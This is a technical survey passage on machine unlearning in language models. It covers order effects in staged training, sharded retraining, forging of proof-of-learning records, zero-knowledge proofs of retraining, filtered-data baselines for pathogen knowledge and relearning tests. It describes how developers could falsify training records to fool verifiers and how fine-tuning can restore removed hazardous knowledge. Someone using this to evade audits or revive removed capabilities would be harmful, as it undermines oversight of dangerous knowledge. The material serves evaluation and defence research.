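| Position of refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
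|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

For the smallest Llama model, a score of 7.9 means the probability of a refusal fell by a factor of about 2,700, while a score of 0.2 means it fell by a factor of about 1.2. In the largest Qwen model, refusals became more likely when the refusal stage came last. The side effect on mathematics test accuracy also differed between orderings, by 24 percentage points for Llama 13B and 28 for Qwen 14B.

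Yu and colleagues call the slow forgetting of the last stage a recency effect. They report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their published scores contain two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. The slow forgetting probably occurs because a model that has just learned the refusals has little error left on them, so gradients are small and ascent starts slowly. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove an extreme version of this. If a model fits every training example perfectly, its error gradients are all zero, and an update based on them only adds whatever noise the method includes. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues also found pairs of Llama models that made nearly identical predictions before unlearning and then diverged.

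In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They taught the model the three kinds of response in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the compliant wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned the removed wording first, the other compliant wording also became less likely than the refusal.

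Yu and colleagues call the second outcome deep forgetting and generally prefer it, which makes sense if the goal is to prevent unsafe answers. But it is probably further from what retraining would produce, because a model trained on the other compliant wording but not the removed one would presumably still assign the other wording a high probability.

Most of the results come from only one run per ordering. When the researchers repeated the Qwen 1.5B runs with four seeds, the differences between orderings persisted, although the uncertainty grew as unlearning went on. They didn't train a model without the refusal stage, so they measured how far the unlearned models were from one another but not how far any of them was from the target.

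### Whether retraining has to keep the order of stages

Yu and colleagues conclude that retrain equivalence is "an ill-posed target for local unlearning algorithms" when training happens in stages. They reason that a local method turns models with different training histories into different models, so it can't turn all of them into the one retrained model. This is a good reason to distrust local methods, but it doesn't show that the target is badly defined, because retraining would reach it whatever the original model's history was.

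The argument also assumes that all the histories share one target, but whether they do depends on what retraining means. Suppose each stage of training moves the earlier one-number model, which starts at 0, halfway towards that stage's value. The value is 4 for stage A and 8 for stage B. Training on A and then B gives 5, while training on B and then A gives 4. If the original run also included a hazardous stage, retraining without it gives 5 or 4, depending on the order of the remaining stages.

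*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) defines the target for a series of tasks as the result of running the same procedure on the remaining tasks in their original order. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for systems that keep receiving data. After a deletion, the system's answers must have the same distribution as if the deleted item had never arrived, but the surviving items keep their original time stamps. The paper contrasts this with history independence, a stricter property that also requires the system's memory to reveal nothing about the order in which the surviving items arrived.

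A single target for every history would require something like history independence. Staged training lacks this property even when nobody deletes anything, since training on A then B gives a different model from training on B then A. It seems unreasonable to require unlearning to erase an effect of order that retraining would preserve. The order of the stages is part of the training procedure that defines the target, so a developer who would never teach refusals before general text has no reason to train the comparison model in that order.

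Keeping the order makes the target well defined, but gradient ascent still can't be relied on to reach it. In the theorem, the two histories may now have different targets, but the distance between those targets is fixed, while the unlearned models move apart without limit. After enough steps, at least one model must be far from its own target.

The language-model experiments are even harder to dismiss because the three other stages always came in the same order. Removing the refusal stage therefore leaves the same sequence in all four cases, and retraining would give all four models a single reference distribution, even under the rule that keeps the order. In the smaller experiment, removing the wording likewise reduces the six orders to two sequences. Each sequence corresponds to three histories, two of which led to shallow forgetting and one to deep forgetting.

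Yu and colleagues propose an "impossibility triangle", in which an algorithm can have at most two of three properties: retrain equivalence, local unlearning, and ignorance of the training history. But they prove this only for gradient ascent on linear models, and their experiments test only three methods. Models with different histories also have different weights, so another local algorithm might be able to use the weights to infer the correction each model needs. Radić and colleagues' result does not have this gap, because their algorithm receives identical inputs in cases that need different outputs.

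Princeton Language and Intelligence's web summary of *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* limits the impossibility claim to cases where "we don't know how these training stages are ordered". A model's developer knows the order, but someone who downloads an open model and tries to remove its knowledge of pathogens usually knows neither the order nor the rest of the training data.

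### Using retained data or preparing in advance

Yu and colleagues exclude three kinds of method from their claims: those that use information about the retain set, those that change training to make later deletion possible, and those that offer formal guarantees under stronger assumptions about the model or access to data. These methods can use information that local unlearning lacks, but they need extra data, storage or computation.

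Many methods use retained data to protect useful abilities, typically by training on some of it while raising the error on the forget set. Even a method that does both isn't guaranteed to move the model towards the retrained one, and the failures that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found in logistic regression occurred with such a method. Yu and colleagues add that methods tend to need more retained data as the data becomes more varied, which is a serious problem for a general language model.

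Block and colleagues define the target as the simplest model that fits the retain set perfectly, for example the one with the smallest weights. A good fit alone can't define the target, because the original model already fits the retain set. Their method simplifies the original model while trying to keep its predictions on retained examples unchanged, and they prove that it reaches the target exactly for some linear models. But ordinary training might not produce the simplest model, and large language models don't fit most of their training text perfectly.

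A developer can also save information during training. Hu and colleagues store how much each task changed the weights, along with the curvature of the error, which they use to estimate how later tasks altered that change. They tested this on 30 successive image tasks, training only a small classifier of about 420,000 weights on top of an existing network. Retraining took 951 seconds, while the two main versions of their method took 269 and 284 seconds and ended about 0.009 from the retrained weights. A method that stored nothing and relied on later tasks to dilute the earlier ones ended 0.084 away.

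The faster of those two versions needed about six times as much memory as retraining, while the slower one needed about 20% more than retraining. Order again mattered, even though the method accounted for it, and the faster version's final error roughly doubled when the researchers deleted the same tasks in a less convenient sequence. The formal guarantee also requires the developer to add noise to the published model.

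Many training programs use an optimizer that keeps a running record of recent updates to compute the next one, so deleted data can leave traces in that record as well as in the weights. *Form and Function* (2026) reports that clearing the affected part of the record was not enough to undo a deletion's effects. Replaying a stretch of the training history worked best of the practical methods it tested, and the paper predicts better recovery when the replay covers more of the relevant history.

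An exact replay like Abdullah X's is possible only if the developer kept the records and checkpoints from the start, so it can't repair an arbitrary existing model. If a hazardous document appeared early in training, the replay also has to cover nearly the whole run.

Sharded training reduces how much training a developer has to repeat to delete data. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version called SISA, which divides the training data into shards and trains one model on each. The models vote on every answer. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model before each new slice. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a developer who wants to delete one document from the 30th slice of a shard goes back to that shard's model saved after slice 29 and retrains from there. The other 19 models weren't trained on the document, so they need no changes.

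This gives exact unlearning, but the reference distribution is now that of a sharded system, which can be much less accurate than a single model trained on all the data. Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast, losing less than 2 percentage points of accuracy in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image task, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about 2 points, but the guarantee then did not cover the pretraining data.

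Sharding also increases the computation needed to use a model. For fine-tuned language models, *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) calculates that n shards reduce the computation for a deletion to roughly 1/n of a full run but multiply the computation for every answer by n. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical for large language models because of the resources needed for storage, retraining and use. *SoK* (2026), a survey, concludes that later refinements have not removed the trade-off between reducing the computation for deletions and having to maintain many models.

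One refinement trains a separate small set of added weights on each slice, so that the developer can delete a slice by switching off its weights and those of all later slices. Deleting an early slice therefore disables almost all the added weights. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) addresses this by training extra copies in advance, each with the slices in a different order, and keeping whichever copy is least damaged by the deletion.

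Sharding suits privacy requests, which usually affect a few records at a time, but hazardous knowledge is spread more widely. If a developer scatters 100 hazardous documents at random across 20 shards, each shard has a 0.6% chance of containing none of them, so nearly every model needs retraining. Slicing also saves little retraining, because each shard holds about five of the documents and the earliest will often be near the start. Putting all the suspect documents in one shard or at the end of training would save more, but a developer who can identify them before training could leave them out.

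## Checking evidence about how the model was trained

A developer may claim that a model was never trained on the forget set, because they either retrained it from scratch without those documents or left them out from the start. A verifier, such as a regulator, can't confirm this from the finished weights, since training on different data can produce the same weights. The verifier can instead ask for the training record and check whether the training happened as described.

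### Proof of learning and proof of unlearning

The best-known kind of record is proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to help developers show they had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer regularly saves the weights as checkpoints, along with the batches of examples and the update rule's settings. To test a step, the verifier loads the checkpoint before it, repeats the update on the recorded batch, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint.

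Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, express the test as an inequality. Let wᵢ be the weights before step i, xᵢ the batch, and g the update rule. A record is valid if, at every step,

d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ τ,

where d is the distance between two sets of weights and τ is the tolerance. The verifier usually has to allow some tolerance because hardware can round the same sums differently.

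Repeating a training step requires more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking fine-tuning, also saves the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the position in the data, because leaving these out can change the next update. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, so at four bytes per number, a full checkpoint of a model with a billion weights takes about 12 gigabytes. Saving one at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.2 petabytes.

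Thudi and colleagues show why proof of learning fails when extended to a proof of unlearning, in which the developer retrains and submits a record whose batches contain nothing from the forget set. Proof of learning guards against a thief who has only the final model and must invent a whole training run. But the developer already has a genuine record and only needs to change the entries for batches that included the forget set.

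### How a record can list the wrong data

Each update depends on an average over the batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. In the earlier one-number model, the program read documents 3 and 4 together. They average 3.5, as do documents 2 and 5. A record that lists documents 2 and 5 instead would have the same checkpoints and the same final model, 7.58, but would omit document 3. A verifier who expects each document once per pass would notice that documents 2 and 5 now appear twice, but Thudi and colleagues' definition of a valid record does not restrict the order or repetition of the data.

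This kind of substitution is called forging. A dataset D′ forges a dataset D if every exact record of training on D has a counterpart that uses only batches from D′, has the same checkpoints, and is valid within the tolerance. If such a D′ doesn't contain the forget set, the developer can present an unchanged model as one trained without it.

Thudi and colleagues' main theorem is that if the examples in two datasets are independent draws from the same source, the probability that one dataset can forge the other approaches 1 as the batches get larger. This happens because the average update from any large batch is close to the overall average. They also prove that almost any dataset can be enlarged, for any tolerance above zero, into one that a completely separate dataset can forge within that tolerance.

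The theorem guarantees little at ordinary batch sizes. For a single record of m steps, the probability of forging it within a tolerance of 2a is at least

[(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]ᵐ, where q = σ²/(b·a²).

Here b is the batch size, n is the number of batches in D′, and σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary. If σ² is 1, a is 0.01 and the run has 1,000 steps, batches need roughly 100 million examples to guarantee a 90% chance. But this lower bound is crude, and much smaller batches might be enough in practice.

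Thudi and colleagues tested this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked training steps that had used a particular image and searched for substitute batches without it. With 1,000 images per batch, the distance between the recorded weights and the weights the substitute batch would produce was about 10⁻⁶ in each of 100 trials, before any hardware noise. When they drew the substitutes from a pool of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance stayed below 10⁻⁴. They tested a sample of individual steps and did not forge an entire record.

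The theorem assumes that both datasets come from the same source, so a second sample of web text would contain its own documents about pathogens. The theorem therefore applies when a developer removes a few listed documents and keeps many similar ones. If the developer removes all such documents, the retain set no longer resembles a random sample from the original source, and the theorem doesn't apply.

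### Whether unlearning is undefined over weights

Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can define unlearning by looking at the weights alone. If training can reach the same weights with or without an example, then a model with those weights counts as having both learned and unlearned that example.

This is a sound objection to any definition that requires only that some training run on the retain set could have produced the model. A developer could satisfy such a definition by doing nothing. However, the formal definitions of unlearning compare how likely procedures are to produce each model, and two procedures can produce the same models with very different probabilities.

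Suppose training on all the data produces a model in some set S 30% of the time, while retraining does so 0.1% of the time, and either process can produce every model in S. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the (ε,δ) definition allows an unlearning procedure to produce models in S at most 1.65 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.2%, of the time. A procedure that leaves the original model unchanged produces them 30% of the time, so it does not meet the definition.

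Thudi and colleagues argue that forging can also match distributions, because a developer could change how often training draws each batch from D′ so that the forged checkpoints occur as often as the original ones. But this changes the training procedure. The new sampling rule would have to imitate batches that contained the forget set, whereas ordinary retraining draws its batches without regard to the removed data. Forging therefore doesn't undermine a definition over distributions, as long as the definition specifies how training draws its batches.

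Their proposal is compatible with this. They want to define unlearning by an algorithm whose properties ensure removal, and they want the developer to provide evidence of having followed it. The (ε,δ) definition already compares procedures, so it can meet the first requirement. Forging threatens the second, because a developer can claim to have followed a procedure without doing so.

Someone who forges a record of retraining also leaves an obvious clue, because the supposedly retrained model has the same weights as the original. Abdullah X's deletion tests show that different ways of removing the same documents lead to different weights even when the seed stays the same. A verifier with a copy of the original model should therefore be very suspicious of an identical "retrained" one, and could choose a new seed for the retraining. This doesn't help when a developer claims the original model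 never trained on the data, because there is no earlier model to compare.

### How closely a forged step can match

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions that a verifier can check efficiently at a checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other batch could have produced exactly the recorded update. The conditions held at every checkpoint sampled, including ones that earlier methods had classed as forgeable.

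The two results conflict mainly because they use different definitions of forging. Thudi and colleagues count a near match as forging, while Baluta and colleagues require an exact one. Baluta and colleagues defend the stricter standard by showing that small errors grow during training and produce noticeably different final models. Those differences would expose someone who retrained from a forged step onwards. But someone who only rewrites a record keeps the original checkpoints, and the verifier restarts from a recorded checkpoint at each step, so the errors don't grow.

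Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, asked whether forging errors are small enough to pass as hardware noise. They trained four models, ranging from 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, on census records, images and film reviews. They repeated each recorded step ten times to measure the noise, then ran the published forging methods on the image models and the film-review model.

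With 32-bit numbers, the noise ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise. The same was true of one 16-bit format. In another, bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits, the factor fell to about 100. A verifier who knows the noise level would reject forgeries like these.

Replacing a single example was easier to hide, but the error ranged from close to the noise to nearly 100,000 times as large. It depended on how well the model already predicted the example. A well-learned example barely affects the update, so swapping it for another changes little, but few examples are well learned early in training.

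Hazardous documents scattered thinly through a corpus are probably easier to hide than a concentrated block, because a forger needs to replace only one document in each affected batch. If training makes several passes over the data, the forger must succeed each time the document appears, including early in training. A large language model may train on a document only once, so the forger has only one step to falsify, but the model may predict the document poorly at that point.

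Suliman and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with Thudi and colleagues' earlier MNIST experiment. Both groups used the same kind of network and learning rate, but Suliman and colleagues' figures imply errors of at least 10⁻⁴ when replacing a whole batch, about 100 times what Thudi and colleagues reported. Even the error Thudi and colleagues reported is well above the 10⁻⁸ noise that Suliman and colleagues measured when they repeated MNIST training on the same type of chip.

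Suliman and colleagues also studied exact forging with invented examples, which the 2023 proof didn't cover. In a fully connected network, two different examples with ordinary labels never give exactly the same update. For larger batches, there can be infinitely many exact matches if pixels may take any value. Real images allow only 256 levels per pixel, and nobody has an efficient way to find a match within this limit. They suspect that finding one is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

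Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare near matches are. Under certain assumptions about the model, the volume of data points whose updates match a given one within tolerance τ shrinks at least as fast as

τ^((d − r)/2).

Here d is the number of values in each data point and r depends on the model, with r = 2 for linear regression. If d is 22 and r is 2, halving the tolerance shrinks this bound by a factor of 1,024. The result doesn't contradict the forging theorem, in which the tolerance stays fixed while the batches grow.

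An accidental match is unlikely, but someone can still construct one deliberately. Dixit and colleagues argue that constructed examples would look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. This seems plausible for images with strange pixel values or batches of nonsense text. Near-copies are a harder case because they look normal and can produce almost the same update. Web text is full of them, so no one needs to construct them.

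### How the tolerance leaves room for deception

A verifier wants to accept every honest record, so the tolerance must be at least as large as the noise in an honest run. Suliman and colleagues' measurements for the MNIST network show how much that can vary:

| How the verifier repeats a step | Largest honest error |
|---|---|
| Same type of chip, deterministic settings | 0 |
| Same type of chip, ordinary settings | About 10⁻⁸ |
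| Different type of chip, ordinary settings | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Different type of chip, deterministic settings | About 10⁻⁶ |
| bfloat16 numbers | About 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose the verifier measures noise of 10⁻⁸ on their own chip and uses that as the tolerance. An honest developer who trained on a different chip could have an error of 10⁻⁶ and fail. If the verifier raises the tolerance to 10⁻⁶, forged steps with errors up to 100 times the noise on the verifier's chip will also pass.

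The tolerance applies to each step separately, so over 100,000 steps, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows a total unexplained movement of up to 0.1, before later training magnifies any of it. Suliman and colleagues describe other attacks that exploit the tolerance by making very small updates. These attacks require the forger to know the tolerance in advance, and a very low learning rate would itself look suspicious. A verifier can therefore make deception harder by keeping the tolerance secret and checking that the training settings are sensible.

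Baluta and colleagues would accept no error, because they expect the same seed, software and hardware to reproduce the same numbers. Suliman and colleagues confirmed this for repeated runs on one type of chip with deterministic settings, but they consider it unrealistic to demand an exact match when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware.

### Replaying a run exactly

Training that gives identical results on different hardware would largely settle this disagreement. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, describes a language model trained this way. Its developers fixed the order of the sums inside each chip, the order of the data across the cluster, and the order in which machines combined their results. Anyone can replay any step on a single ordinary machine and should get exactly the recorded bits. Gensyn released the full pretraining dataset, every intermediate checkpoint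 and the tools for checking them.

Exact replay lets the verifier set the tolerance to zero, so a forger would need an exact match. At each step that satisfies Baluta and colleagues' conditions, those conditions could then rule out substitutes from the existing dataset. But checking the whole run takes about as much computation as training the model, and most commercial developers would be reluctant to publish their data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* also addresses hardware noise, but its method still needs an auditor who can repeat the training.

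Checking a random sample of steps takes much less computation than checking every step. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a fingerprint of the checkpoints after each pass through the data, so a checkpoint that was changed later would no longer match. A public random draw then selects which segments of training the verifier will repeat. The developer can delete the checkpoints for the other segments, which also solves most of the storage problem.

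Random checks are good at catching someone who invented most of a training run, but much worse at catching someone who hid a few documents. Suppose 100 hazardous documents each appeared in a different step of a run with 100,000 steps. A forger needs to falsify only one step in a thousand. A verifier who repeats 100 random steps has about a 90% chance of missing every falsified one, and needs to repeat about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Repeating a falsified step exposes it only if the tolerance is tight enough. Suliman and colleagues say that proving what data a model trained on requires repeating every step, which may be impossible for large language models.

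### Proving a run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer can use one to prove that a particular model came from a particular dataset through the stated updates, while keeping the model and dataset secret. The developer first publishes a commitment to each, which works like a fingerprint and prevents the developer from swapping in a different model or dataset later.

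*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to retraining. The system attaches a 0 or 1 to each training example. A 0 cancels the example's contribution to every update, and the proof shows that the developer applied these values correctly. The dataset commitment stays the same after each deletion, and the proof does not reveal which examples the developer removed or how many.

Correct arithmetic alone doesn't prevent forging, because a developer could correctly train on batches chosen to imitate the removed data. Wang and colleagues therefore choose batches with public randomness that the developer can't control. With 1,024 examples, one of them removed, and batches of ten, a developer who picks freely can choose from about 3.3 × 10²³ batches. Public randomness reduces that to 103 per pass through the data. Wang and colleagues don't calculate the remaining chance of a near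 match, which depends on the model, the data and the size of error that counts as a match.

Public randomness doesn't help if the retain set contains an example that produces almost the same update as the removed one. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that identifies such examples, but they leave open whether the developer should remove them too. In privacy cases, removing another person's record could be unfair to that person, but a near-copy of a dangerous protocol should probably have been in the forget set from the start.

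These proofs take far too much computation for training a large language model. Wang and colleagues tested single steps on a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, and the proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for language models, but only by restricting training to a small set of added weights. Long runs multiply these times:

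| System | What it trains | Proving time per step | Time for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkUnlearner | A network with about 40 weights | 0.94 seconds | 26 hours |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes | 2.9 years |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs | Small sets of weights added to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds | 19 to 36 days |

The table gives only a rough comparison because the systems used different hardware, and more machines could shorten the total time. Checking a finished proof is quick, at 0.2 seconds for zkUnlearner, but *OVIG* (2026) still considers that proof systems require too much computation for routine training of large models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to prove that a model did not use certain data by combining formal guarantees with faster checks of the training state. It notes that statistical methods can usually show only that a model did use the data.

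Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by proving how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves the model's performance on that text without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this approach to verify a hazard score on secret questions, but the proof would contain no information about which data the model had trained on.

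### From a verified record to what the model knows

A complete and genuine record proves which files the developer used from the first checkpoint onward. This covers the model's whole history if training began with random weights. If the developer started from a pretrained model, that model may already have been trained on the forget set, so the developer needs a record of its earlier training too.

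Someone must also examine the files, because a fingerprint can show that a batch contains the listed documents but not whether one of them paraphrases a dangerous protocol. In the veltrin example, a developer could prove that a model was trained on only the 980 documents left after removing everything about making the toxin, yet the model could still infer the fact about cold drying.

For an unlearned model, a truthful record includes the forget set, followed by the steps of the unlearning algorithm. Verifying the record proves that the developer ran that algorithm on that model. This supports a claim of equivalence to retraining if the algorithm provably meets the (ε,δ) definition. Gradient ascent has no such guarantee for large networks, so even a perfect record of it doesn't establish that equivalence.

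Even a record of exact retraining doesn't limit how much the model knows. In the first worked example, the one retrained model in ten that scored above 40% on WMDP would have a record that passes every check.

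## Testing removal against models trained on filtered data

Researchers can measure how a never-exposed model performs by training one without the hazardous text and testing it. A few groups have done this, some using a harmless subject as a stand-in. Each filtered model is an example of the model that never saw the data, for one choice of forget set and one training procedure.

### A language model without the pathogen papers

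*Deep Ignorance* trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, were half web pages and half other material, mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. One run took about 15,600 GPU-hours.

The researchers had another language model extract technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology sample to make a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They treated any document with two or more of these terms as suspect. Their strong filter removed every suspect document, which amounted to 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in annealing. Their weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in annealing it removed only the suspect documents that a classifier also rejected, which amounted to 4.96% of documents. The researchers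 replaced the removed documents with suspect documents that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. They also repeated a little of the remaining data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on WMDP's biology questions, while the strongly filtered model scored 39.9% and the weakly filtered one 41.2%. An evaluator who expected a never-exposed model to score 25%, the rate for random guessing, would have underestimated its score by about 15 points. Much of the remaining score comes from using clues in the answer options. On the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, the strongly filtered model scored 49.1% and the weakly filtered one 56.8%. On the other 868 questions, they scored 34.7% and 33.9%, compared with 43.2% for the unfiltered model.

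Another version of the test hid the options and checked which answer had the highest probability under the model. Both filtered models scored close to 25% in this format.

### Two answers to the same description

Both filtered models fit the description "never saw the hazardous biology". The researchers also tried the two other combinations of filters, so there are four filtered models to compare with the unfiltered one. The third column below shows results on the 868 harder questions, and the fourth shows results for the format with hidden options. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

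| First-stage filter | Annealing filter | Harder questions | Hidden options | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Blocklist (strong) | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% |
| Blocklist (weak) | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% |
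| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% |

Neither of the two main filtered models consistently scores lower than the other. The weakly filtered one did slightly worse on the harder questions and slightly better when the answer options were hidden, but both gaps are small enough that the particular questions asked could explain them. (The strongly filtered model's score itself varies from 34.7% to 35.4% between the paper's tables.) The two models differ most, by 7.7 points, on the 405 easily guessed questions, so the choice of filter may have affected guessing more than knowledge of pathogens.

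The LAMBADA scores are a reason to be cautious about interpreting any of these differences. The weakly filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one at finishing passages of ordinary prose, which removing papers about viruses shouldn't cause. The substitute documents or the training seed could be responsible, but nobody can tell which because the researchers trained only one model with each setup. The error bars in *Deep Ignorance* come from repeating attacks on the same finished models, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

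The filters also removed much harmless text. On a test set that included web documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The weak filter's classifier rejected any document it rated more than about 1% likely to be hazardous. When the researchers raised that threshold to 50% and used the classifier in both stages, the filter removed only 0.94% of first-stage documents, about a ninth as many as the strong filter. They released that model but left it out of their main comparisons. If an unlearned model retains more ordinary virology than the strongly filtered model, its developer may therefore have done nothing wrong.

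### The relearning test

A model can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because something prevents it from using knowledge it still has. A relearning test tries to tell these cases apart by measuring how much more training the model needs before it shows the removed knowledge.

The tester chooses some training text and a score that counts as recovery. They train the unlearned model on the text at several learning rates, which set the size of each update, and count the steps or tokens it needs to reach the score at whichever rate gets there soonest. They try several rates because a badly chosen one can make any model look resistant. The tester must then repeat this with models trained on filtered data, because a model that never had the knowledge will also learn it if trained to. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) gives an example from image classifiers. Under one attack, accuracy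 on a removed category rose from zero to as much as 89% in a model retrained without that category, but only to 65% in a model unlearned with the SCRUB method.

Relearning speed depends on the model's weights, so the formal definition of unlearning covers it. Let N(M) be the number of steps a model M needs to recover. If U is the unlearned model and R the retrained one, the (ε,δ) definition requires, for every number of steps n,

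Pr[N(U) ≤ n] ≤ e^ε · Pr[N(R) ≤ n] + δ.

Suppose retrained models never recover within 300 steps. With δ = 0.01, at most 1% of the unlearning procedure's runs may then produce a model that does, however well its models match retrained ones on ordinary questions.

The choice of training text affects how to interpret a recovery. If the text contains the answers to the test questions, a higher score may reflect new learning. Scores can rise even when the text contains no correct answers. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to rewrite pathogen papers with false information and added the results to the annealing data to make a filtered model even more ignorant, but the model's hazard scores often rose. The study suggests that the false papers may have made the model familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the questions. Training on about 99,000 general multiple-choice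 documents, screened with the blocklist, also raised the scores of an unfiltered and a filtered model by about two points each.

The main relearning test trained each model for two passes over WMDP's biology sample, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, with four runs per model: two updating all the weights and two using LoRA. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training safeguards, most of which fail within a few hundred steps.

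Circuit breaking, one of the methods compared, alters a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. It lowered the hazard score on ordinary multiple-choice questions slightly more than filtering did, so a tester who looked only at those scores would have preferred it. But further training on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology was enough to undo its effect quickly, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

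### A worked comparison

The four filtered models in the table give a rough reference range. Their scores on the 868 harder questions average 35.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The same kind of prediction interval used for retrained models suggests that a fifth filtered model should score between 31.3% and 39.4%. If a developer unlearned the hazardous data from the unfiltered model and it then scored 36%, it would look like a filtered model on this measure.

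The developer then trains all five models on pathogen papers until each scores 43%, as the unfiltered model did. Suppose the filtered models take 5,000, 6,300, 8,000 and 10,000 steps, and the unlearned model takes 300 (these step counts are invented). Such counts tend to differ by ratios rather than by fixed amounts, so the developer calculates the interval from their logarithms.

| | Score before further training | Steps to reach 43% |
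|---|---|---|
| Four filtered models | 34.0% to 36.8% | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Expected range for a fifth | 31.3% to 39.4% | About 2,400 to 20,500 |
| Unlearned model | 36% | 300 |

The unlearned model recovers far too quickly to be mistaken for a filtered one. If it had needed 3,000 steps, four reference models would not have been enough to distinguish it from a filtered model. A recovery time of 50,000 steps would also have fallen outside the reference models' range, so the unlearned model would have failed to imitate retraining, but such slow recovery would not concern people worried about pathogens.

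The interval is meant for reference models that all come from one training procedure. These four were trained on data from different filters, so the range reflects both differences between filters and chance, and may be too wide or too narrow for any single definition of the forget set. A developer who wants to claim equivalence to one filter's models would have to retrain with that filter, using several seeds.

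### How models relearn after unlearning

Unlearning applied after training has mostly produced poor results. The clearest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested the best case for unlearning, as judged by a model's outputs. They trained their original model of English and Korean to reproduce the output probabilities of their English-only comparison model on both languages, until the two models' probabilities were almost identical.

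They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The imitator learned Korean much faster than the comparison model it imitated. A new model trained from random weights to imitate the comparison model learned Korean about as slowly as the comparison model. They found the same pattern for multiplication and division. The models were small, with 100 million weights in the language experiment, but the result is hard to explain unless the original's weights still held something useful for the removed skill.

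Unlearned models can also recover knowledge without being retrained on it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that training unlearned models on hazardous material from one WMDP subject restored their knowledge of another. The paper covers biology and cybersecurity, and text on one contains few answers to questions about the other. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge in these models, although it did in the circuit-breaking experiment. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) cite other studies in which removed knowledge returned after training on harmless data or similar facts, and even after a single training step.

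Some methods barely alter the model. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how sensitive a model's prediction error was to each weight, before and after unlearning. In an eight-billion-weight Llama model, three of the 12 methods changed this sensitivity by less than 0.1% on hazardous text. RMU, a well-known method from Li and colleagues that pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text in a random direction, changed it by about 7%, but also by about 6% on neighbouring text that the model was supposed to keep. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that large changes don't prove removal either.

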